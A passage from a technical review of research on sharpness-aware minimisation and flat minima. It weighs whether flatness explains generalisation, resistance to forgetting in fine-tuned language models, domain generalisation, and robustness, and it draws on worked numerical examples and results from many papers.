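The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by flatness. With layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden activations by their length, some memorising and generalising solutions are again equally flat, but this time SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when the researchers fixed the size of the first layer's weights to stop it from flattening the minimum just by making them larger. Something other than the trace must have led SAM to the generalising solution. Wen and colleagues don't identify it, and another measure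 of sharpness might still distinguish the two kinds of solution.

### Fewer dimensions and better features

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that SAM reduces the rank of the features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. This seems to contradict the results of Springer and colleagues. The researchers estimated the rank by counting the directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. It fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, partly because SAM switches some units off completely.

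One might expect a network with fewer dimensions to represent fewer features. But rank counts every direction with noticeable variance, including those that carry noise or details of individual examples. Suppose the total variance is 100 in each of two networks:

| | Easier feature | Harder feature | Everything else | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 80 | 1 | 38 directions with 0.5 each | 38 |
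| Network 2 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 in total | 2 |

The second network has a much lower rank and represents the harder feature far more strongly. The batch-normalised network of Wen and colleagues is a real example, since its largest units respond almost entirely to the two inputs that matter. Low rank doesn't guarantee good features, though, because a network that kept only the easier feature would have a rank of 1.

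The reduction in rank is probably not why SAM helps. Forcing networks to have low-rank features in another way did not produce SAM's improvement in accuracy, so the researchers concluded that low rank is a side effect. It is less clear whether it is a side effect of flatness. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* describes the connection between flat solutions and simple, low-rank ones as not well understood.

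### How the two explanations overlap

Supporters of the flatness explanation can reasonably reply that Springer and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so the networks they trained with hand-set ratios may also have been flatter. The experiment shows that one can predict the improvement without using flatness, but it doesn't show that flatness stayed the same.

The two explanations also depend on the same quantity. For a batch of one correctly classified example, Springer and colleagues derived approximately

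importance with SAM ÷ importance without SAM = e^(ρ × length of the output's gradient)

This length determines the trace in the formula from Wen and colleagues. If ρ = 0.05, an example with a gradient of length 2 becomes 1.11 times as important, and one with a gradient of length 10 becomes 1.65 times as important. The second example also contributes 25 times as much to the trace as the first. SAM therefore increases importance most for the examples that add most to the sharpness, and this could be part of how it flattens. But changing the importance of examples is not the same as flattening, because making an example more important can make the network fit it more firmly, which may lengthen its gradient.

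The explanations are hard to separate by experiment because they can predict the same result. In the earlier network with a strong feature and a weak one, the weak feature had the flatter minimum. A method that only favoured low curvature would therefore move towards the weak feature, and so would a method that slowed the learning of whichever feature was ahead.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, come closer to separating them by following the features over time. They studied a similar network, a two-layer diagonal linear network, trained on a single example with a logistic loss. The features have sizes μⱼ and all the weights start out equal. Apart from a common factor that sets the overall speed, the network's reliance on feature *j* grows at the rate

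2μⱼ × (1 − ρμⱼ / *n*)

where *n* is again the length of the output's gradient. Gradient descent is the case ρ = 0, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. The table shows the rates for features of size 1 and 2.

| Method | Weak feature | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 4 |
| SAM with ρ = 1, *n* = 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| SAM with ρ = 1, *n* = 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| SAM with ρ = 1, *n* = 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

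When *n* is small, SAM holds back the strong feature or even shrinks it. As the weights grow, *n* grows too, and the strong feature comes to dominate. If the weights start too small, SAM shrinks both features and never fits the example. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero and SAM's solution settles into a fixed direction, that direction is the same as gradient descent's. The result depends on how SAM chooses its step. A less common version, which moves every weight by the same amount, can end up using only the weak feature.

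This timing favours the explanation based on learning rates. A preference for flat minima should matter most near the end of training, but SAM's preference for the weak feature appears early and then disappears. So the number of training steps could determine which feature a SAM-trained network relies on. The proof covers only a very simple network, but Moon and colleagues saw similar behaviour with several examples and deeper networks. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained with SAM gave relatively more weight to faint background pixels than one trained with gradient descent, which also suggests that SAM can strengthen unwanted features.

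### Language models

SAM works less well for training language models from scratch. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that SAM usually had a worse validation loss than AdamW, the standard optimiser, despite using twice as much compute per step.

They traced this to the two terms of the Hessian described earlier. A network can reduce the first term just by becoming overconfident, whether or not its answers are right. The second term depends on the outputs' second derivatives, and reducing it makes the function smoother. In image classifiers, both terms contributed about equally to SAM's push towards flatness. In language models, the first term dominated, and the two mostly opposed each other.

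Their remedy, Functional-SAM, changes one part of the update. For each example, let *J* hold the gradients of the outputs and let *r* be the predicted probabilities minus the right answer. Then

SAM's gradient = average of *J*(*w* + ε)ᵀ × *r*(*w* + ε)

Functional-SAM's gradient = average of *J*(*w* + ε)ᵀ × *r*(*w*)

Functional-SAM did better than SAM and AdamW when all three trained for the same number of steps. Rescaling its uphill move the way AdamW rescales its steps made it better still. The combined method improved results in models of very different sizes, including one with over a billion weights.

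To supporters of flatness, this suggests that SAM had been reducing the wrong kind of sharpness. But it also fits Springer and colleagues' account, in which *r* sets the importance of each example and *J* contains the learning rates of the features. Functional-SAM therefore removes SAM's effect on importance and keeps its effect on learning rates. If this reading is right, giving examples more equal importance helped with the spiral but may harm language modelling. Singh and colleagues measured validation loss, not features, so the idea still needs a direct test.

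The best evidence that flattening itself helps comes from fine-tuning pretrained language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights, fine-tuned them on new tasks and measured how much worse they became at predicting text like their pretraining data. When fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance from a minimum, this forgetting is proportional to the curvature in the direction of the move.

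Pretraining with SAM made a model with 60 million weights forget 80% less when it was fine-tuned on computer code. Its loss on the original text rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the same performance on code. If both models' weights moved equally far, SAM had reduced the relevant curvature to a fifth. The SAM models were no better before fine-tuning, and some were slightly worse. They also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so the difference wasn't just due to SAM training them less.

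Watts and colleagues got similar benefits from AdamW by raising the peak learning rate or by shortening the final period in which the learning rate falls. Neither change involves an uphill move, so SAM's effects on examples and learning rates can't explain these benefits. All three methods, however, should lead to flatter minima. The shortest final period they tried, 5% of training, caused the least forgetting, although 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate late in pretraining leads to deeper but narrower basins.

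Resistance to forgetting is close to what flatness means, since fine-tuning changes the weights and the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from a flat minimum. It doesn't show that the network has learned better features, because a flat minimum would preserve a shortcut just as well as a useful skill.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, also changes the weights. Watts and colleagues trained an existing model with a billion weights further using SAM, and it then lost 40% less performance when they stored its weights in 4 bits. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports smaller benefits for a model with 70 million weights, where the choice of optimiser mattered more than whether it was sharpness-aware. Storing that model in 4 bits raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10.96% after training with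 Muon and by 10.20% after training with a sharpness-aware version of Muon. Making AdamW sharpness-aware reduced the increase by a similar amount, from 11.12% to about 10.4%, but making SGD sharpness-aware did not reduce it.

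## Whether flatness explains behaviour on unfamiliar data

A flat minimum tolerates changes to a network's weights well, including those made by fine-tuning and quantisation. Unfamiliar data change the loss rather than the weights, but many researchers expect flatness to help here too. They reason that if new data from the same source shift the loss landscape a little, data from a different source should shift it further, and the width of the minimum should matter more.

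### Training on some domains and testing on another

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method based on this idea for domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several kinds of image and must then handle a new kind. In the PACS collection, for example, a network might learn to recognise dogs and horses from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise them in sketches.

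SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every step in one stretch of a training run. The stretch starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains first stops falling, and ends once that loss has stayed 20–30% above its level when the stretch began. Cha and colleagues observed that ordinary training tended to end near the edge of a flat valley, while the average lay closer to the middle. When they moved the weights in random directions, the loss rose less for SWAD's solutions than for those of ordinary training or SAM.

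They tested SWAD on five collections from DomainBed, a standard benchmark for domain generalisation. One, TerraIncognita, consists of wildlife-camera pictures like those of Beery and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on domains the networks had not trained on.

| Method | Average accuracy | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 46.1% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 43.3% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 50.0% |
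| SWAD with SAM | 65.5% | 45.3% |

The best earlier method in their comparison averaged 64.5%, so SWAD was a large improvement by the standards of this benchmark. Part of the gain came from longer training, because Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on the largest collection. When they reran ordinary training with the extra steps, it averaged 64.2%, 2.7 points below SWAD.

"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" also tested whether SWAD was just a better way to train image classifiers. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, raised accuracy on familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD reached 97.7% and 87.1%. Higher accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't explain SWAD's advantage on unfamiliar domains. But SAM, which also looks for flat minima, did not significantly improve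 accuracy on unfamiliar domains, reaching only 85.5%.

Other researchers have continued in this direction. *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023) distinguishes the kind of flatness that SAM seeks, a small rise in loss nearby, from a kind based on the size of the gradient. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared SAM and seven variants of it with Adam on four small tasks:

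| Training data | Test data | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright digits | digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Digits | digits with every pixel value raised by 1 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Forest plots nearest to water | plots furthest from water | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Oldest school portraits | most recent portraits | 86.4% | 87.8% |

SAM's average gain is 3.4 percentage points. (Schapiro and Zhao's figure of 4.76% is the relative improvement.) About two-thirds of that gain came from the digits with raised pixel values, and SAM hardly helped with rotation. Learning rate also confounds the comparison. The SAM runs used 0.01 and the Adam runs used 0.001, and a higher learning rate can change both flatness and accuracy by itself.

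### What the bounds guarantee

Cha and colleagues supported SWAD with a theorem. Leaving out some details, it has the form

loss on the new domain ≤ highest training loss near the weights + distance between the domains + sampling term

The first term is small at a flat minimum with low training loss. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new domains give to the same set of inputs. The theorem assumes that the same rule determines the right label in every domain.

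That assumption holds for the cow-and-camel photographs if the label always means the animal, so the bound can fairly be tested on them. Suppose 95% of the training photographs show an animal on its usual background, while the new domain has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. The distance between the domains is then 0.45. A classifier that uses the background is wrong on 5% of the training photographs and 50% of those in the new domain, while one that uses the animal makes no errors in either. If the loss counts errors, the theorem can't guarantee an error rate below 50% for the first classifier or 45% for the second, however flat their minima are, because flattening reduces only the first term of the bound and the shift in backgrounds is measured by the second.

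Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, connected the two more closely. They divide the space of labelled examples into *K* regions and prove that, with high probability,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + *Md* + 2ε + sampling term

Here *M* is the largest possible loss. The distance *d* is the difference between the share of training examples and the share of new examples in each region, summed over all regions. ε is the largest possible difference in loss between a training example and any other point in its region. A shift that only moves examples within their regions adds nothing to *d*, which is this bound's advantage over the earlier one. With 100 regions, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.36*M*.

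Their second theorem limits ε by a sharpness measure based on relative flatness, but under strong assumptions. The loss must vary smoothly within each region, and the training example with the highest loss in a region must lie close to a point where the loss is lowest for that region. The network must also have one hidden layer with random weights that never change, so training adjusts only the output weights and the network learns no new features. The theorem therefore can't show that flat minima contain better learned features.

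The new bound also doesn't usefully limit the loss when the backgrounds change. Suppose each combination of animal and background has its own region, and the new data contain only the two combinations that made up 5% of the training photographs. Then *d* is 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. If cows on grass and cows on beaches share a region instead, ε must be at least as large as the difference in loss between them, which is large for a network that relies on the background. In the two-weight model, that network's minimum is exactly as flat as that of a network that relies on the animal.

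### Flatness or averaging?

Even if the bounds are loose, SWAD might still owe its success to flatness. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that it owes it to averaging. For networks whose weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the outputs. Researchers have long known that averaging the outputs of several networks, called ensembling, reduces error. With squared error and *M* networks (here a number of networks, not a loss),

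expected error ≈ bias² + variance/*M* + covariance × (*M* − 1)/*M*

The bias is the mistake the networks make on average. The variance measures how much one network's predictions vary between runs, and the covariance how far different networks err in the same direction. The formula for expected error includes the squared bias, the variance, the covariance and the number of networks averaged, but not flatness. If the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.03, one network has an expected error of 0.14, while an average of 20 has about 0.07.

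Several results favour this account. Ramé and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of pictures of household objects and tested them on a fourth kind, artworks. A simple weight average and SAM gave similarly flat minima, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, but the weight average was more accurate. Combining them gave the flattest minima but no further gain in accuracy. In another experiment, averaging the weights of 20 separate runs gave 67.3% accuracy with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM. Cha and colleagues had found the same pattern, as the first table shows. Both groups suspected that SAM makes the averaged networks too similar, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that networks saved at different points in a SAM run shared more of their mistakes.

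The most direct evidence comes from averaging networks' outputs instead of their weights. In Ramé and colleagues' own runs, ordinary training reached a mean accuracy of 64.6% across the five DomainBed collections. Averaging the weights of 20 runs gave 66.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 67.1%. Averaging outputs keeps all 20 networks separate, so there is no single minimum whose flatness could explain the gain.

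SWAD's minima were flatter than SAM's by Cha and colleagues' measure, so the ranking of those two methods is consistent with the flatness explanation. The shape of the loss landscape also affects whether averaging works at all. When the runs used very different settings, the averaged network could do worse than its members, presumably because the loss was higher between them. This suggests that the networks need to share a basin, but it doesn't show that the basin's width causes the improvement. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls the relationship between flatness and out-of-distribution performance unclear, and cites work that found flaws in SWAD's theory.

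The formula also predicts that averaging won't correct errors the networks share, because averaging doesn't reduce bias. If all 20 networks call a cow on a beach a camel, their average will too. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on coloured digits, using a test set that reversed the relationship between colour and label. The shifts in the DomainBed collections, by contrast, mostly change how the images look without reversing the old cues. Cha and colleagues also tested SWAD on ImageNet photographs with changed backgrounds, and accuracy rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

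### Flatter networks that do worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the adaptive sharpness of already trained networks on ImageNet training images and compared it with the networks' errors on three unfamiliar collections: sketches, artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

When sharpness was not corrected for the scale of the outputs, the flattest of the 56 vision transformers trained from scratch tended to make the most errors on these collections. The correction removed the consistent trend. Whether or not the networks were trained with dropout or a related method, those with stronger weight decay fairly consistently made fewer errors on unfamiliar images, but their sharpness did not distinguish them from the others.

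The 72 CLIP models, which all came from the same pretrained model, gave the clearest evidence against flatness as an explanation. Flatter models made more errors on all three unfamiliar datasets, with or without the correction.

The 50 BERT models came from the set of 100 that differ in their use of word overlap. Their error rates on HANS vary widely, so there was plenty of variation for sharpness to predict. The correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any HANS test and was slightly negative on some.

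These results refute the general claim that flatter networks do better on unfamiliar data, but they don't show that sharpness is beneficial. In the CLIP models in particular, something else probably affects both sharpness and errors.

### Low learning rates and pretrained features

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may explain this. CLIP learned its features from a far larger collection of images than ImageNet, and those features work well on sketches and paintings. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes them little and also tends to leave the network at a sharper minimum. Sharper CLIP models could therefore make fewer errors simply because they kept more of their original features. In the data, higher learning rates went with both flatter minima and more errors on the unfamiliar collections.

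The BERT models all used the same learning rate and differed only in their random seeds. If the learning rate causes the relationship, the relationship should disappear among these models, and it did. This explanation fits the vision transformers less well, because they had no features learned from a larger dataset to preserve. Differences in their confidence may matter more, since the trend depended on the correction for output scale.

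Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured the change in features directly in language models. They fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each on example conversations, using a range of learning rates, and tested them on six tasks of general ability. Every model lost some ability, and among models with the same training loss, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates lost more.

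To see why, they compared each model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning by measuring the angle between the main directions in which the activations vary. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the representations further. The rotation grew in proportion to the step size, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Suppose doubling the step doubles the rotation but makes the drop in loss only 1.5 times as large. If these effects add up over many steps, the larger steps cause a third more rotation by the time the model reaches the same loss.

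### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

Other recent work on language models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Rofin and colleagues found that sharper base models forgot more when fine-tuned. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed level while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. Forgetting and the rotation of features increased at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

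Watts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time by changing how they pretrained their models. In their experiments, SAM's advantage over AdamW grew as pretraining increased from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. In a model with a billion weights, a late stage of training with SAM reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) omits the final decrease in the learning rate altogether, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. According to Rofin and colleagues, it found that sharper models did worse after fine-tuning, both on the fine-tuning task and on other tasks.

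So a low learning rate goes with a sharper minimum in both stages, but the consequences differ:

| When the learning rate is low | Sharpness | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | sharper base model | fine-tuning damages them more |
| Fine-tuning | sharper fine-tuned model (seen with CLIP) | fine-tuning damages them less |

The approximation that Watts and colleagues use helps to reconcile these results:

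forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining raises the curvature, while lowering it during fine-tuning can reduce the distance. Halving the distance cuts forgetting to a quarter. The formula doesn't include the sharpness of the fine-tuned model on its new task, which Andriushchenko and colleagues measured. A base model's flatness can therefore help it keep its abilities even though the flattest fine-tuned models do worst.

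Rofin and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for tasks that differ from the fine-tuning data but test abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Good performance on these tasks shows that the model has kept those abilities, not that it can handle unfamiliar situations. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly uses flatness to preserve pretrained representations, in models that control robots by following spoken or written instructions.

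*TuneAhead* (2026), a tool that predicts how well fine-tuning will go before it finishes, uses the average rise in loss under random noise as one of its signals, and treats a small rise as a sign of better performance under distribution shift. Its evidence is that a small rise went with smoother training and more accurate predictions, which does not show that performance under shift improves. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined how sharpness relates to generalisation for LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning only a small set of added weights.

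### Two tests with opposite answers

Even a better measure of flatness cannot determine what the labels stand for when the training data also fit another interpretation. Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass, labelled 1, or a camel on sand, labelled 0. The labels could stand for the animal or the ground.

Now take new photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, and make two test sets from them. One labels each photograph by the animal and the other by the ground. Every answer that is right on one test is wrong on the other, so for any network

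error on the animal test + error on the ground test = 100%

Across any collection of networks, the correlation between sharpness and error on one test is therefore exactly the negative of the correlation between sharpness and error on the other. If sharpness has a correlation of 0.6 with error on the animal test, so that flatter networks tend to do better there, its correlation with error on the ground test is −0.6. The same is true of the norm of the weights, the learning coefficient, validation accuracy and any other quantity computed from the network and its training data.

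Flatness can still help predict one of the tests, but the prediction needs an assumption about the shift. At least two different assumptions would each be enough.

- The shift is small. New examples stay close to training examples in the network's feature space, and nearby points have the same right label. This is roughly the situation that the theorems of Petzka and colleagues and of Zou and colleagues describe. It may hold for a new camera of the same kind, but not for a cow on a beach if the network looks mainly at the ground.
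- The features at flat minima are the ones that stay reliable. This is plausible when the alternative is memorising individual examples. It is less plausible when the alternative is a simple shortcut, since Scimeca and colleagues found a flatter surface around the solution that used colour than around the one that used orientation.

One could check the second assumption with a few labelled photographs from the new situation. But one could also use those photographs to measure each network's error directly, and flatness would then add little information.

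Training on several domains supplies some of the missing information. If the cows appear in meadows in one domain and on beaches in another, a network that relies on the ground to recognise them no longer fits the training data. This may be one reason methods that seek flat minima look better on DomainBed than in the comparisons by Andriushchenko and colleagues, although the two sets of experiments also differ in almost everything else.

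### Corrupted images, changed environments and adversarial inputs

The case for flatness should be stronger when the input changes only slightly and the right answer stays the same. For example, a photograph of a cow still shows a cow after slight blurring or added noise. The argument behind relative flatness, which links changes in the weights to changes in the features, applies here.

The evidence on corrupted images is mixed. SWAD lowered a standard error score on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 57.6 to 55.7, but like the other results, this one doesn't clearly separate the effect of flatness from that of averaging. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no clear trend between sharpness and errors on corrupted images in their networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularised networks were often both sharper and more robust, but one of their methods was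 augmentation, which could improve robustness directly, regardless of its effect on sharpness.

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lee and Yoon that linked the robustness of trained agents to flatter minima at the end of training. This link makes sense if a change in the environment, such as a slightly weaker motor, acts like a small error in the agent's actions. A small change to the last layer's weights produces the same kind of error. There is less reason to expect a flat minimum to help if the agent has learned to pursue the wrong goal and the new environment exposes this.

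Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered slightly, in whatever direction most harms the network's performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Stutz and colleagues that related average-case flatness to robustness against such inputs. In 2026, Walter and colleagues used an upper bound on relative flatness to calculate a certificate, a distance within which no change to the input can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount.

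Opazo showed that this certificate is invalid. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes for individual examples average to zero, but each slope needn't be zero. Suppose three training examples all have the input 1, and two are labelled 1 and the other 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, but the formula behind the certificate allows a rise of only 0.000011. The formula includes the curvature but omits the slope, which matters most for small changes.

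The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of five image classifiers in the most harmful direction. When the certificate promised that the loss would rise by at most 0.1, it rose by more in 24% of cases. A corrected version limits the rise for a feature change of length ρ to

ρ × slope + ρ² × *D*²/8

where the slope is that of the example's own loss with respect to its features, and *D* is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. This bound held in every case tested. It protects against changes to the features, so a guarantee for the image itself also needs a limit on how much the features can change when the pixels do.
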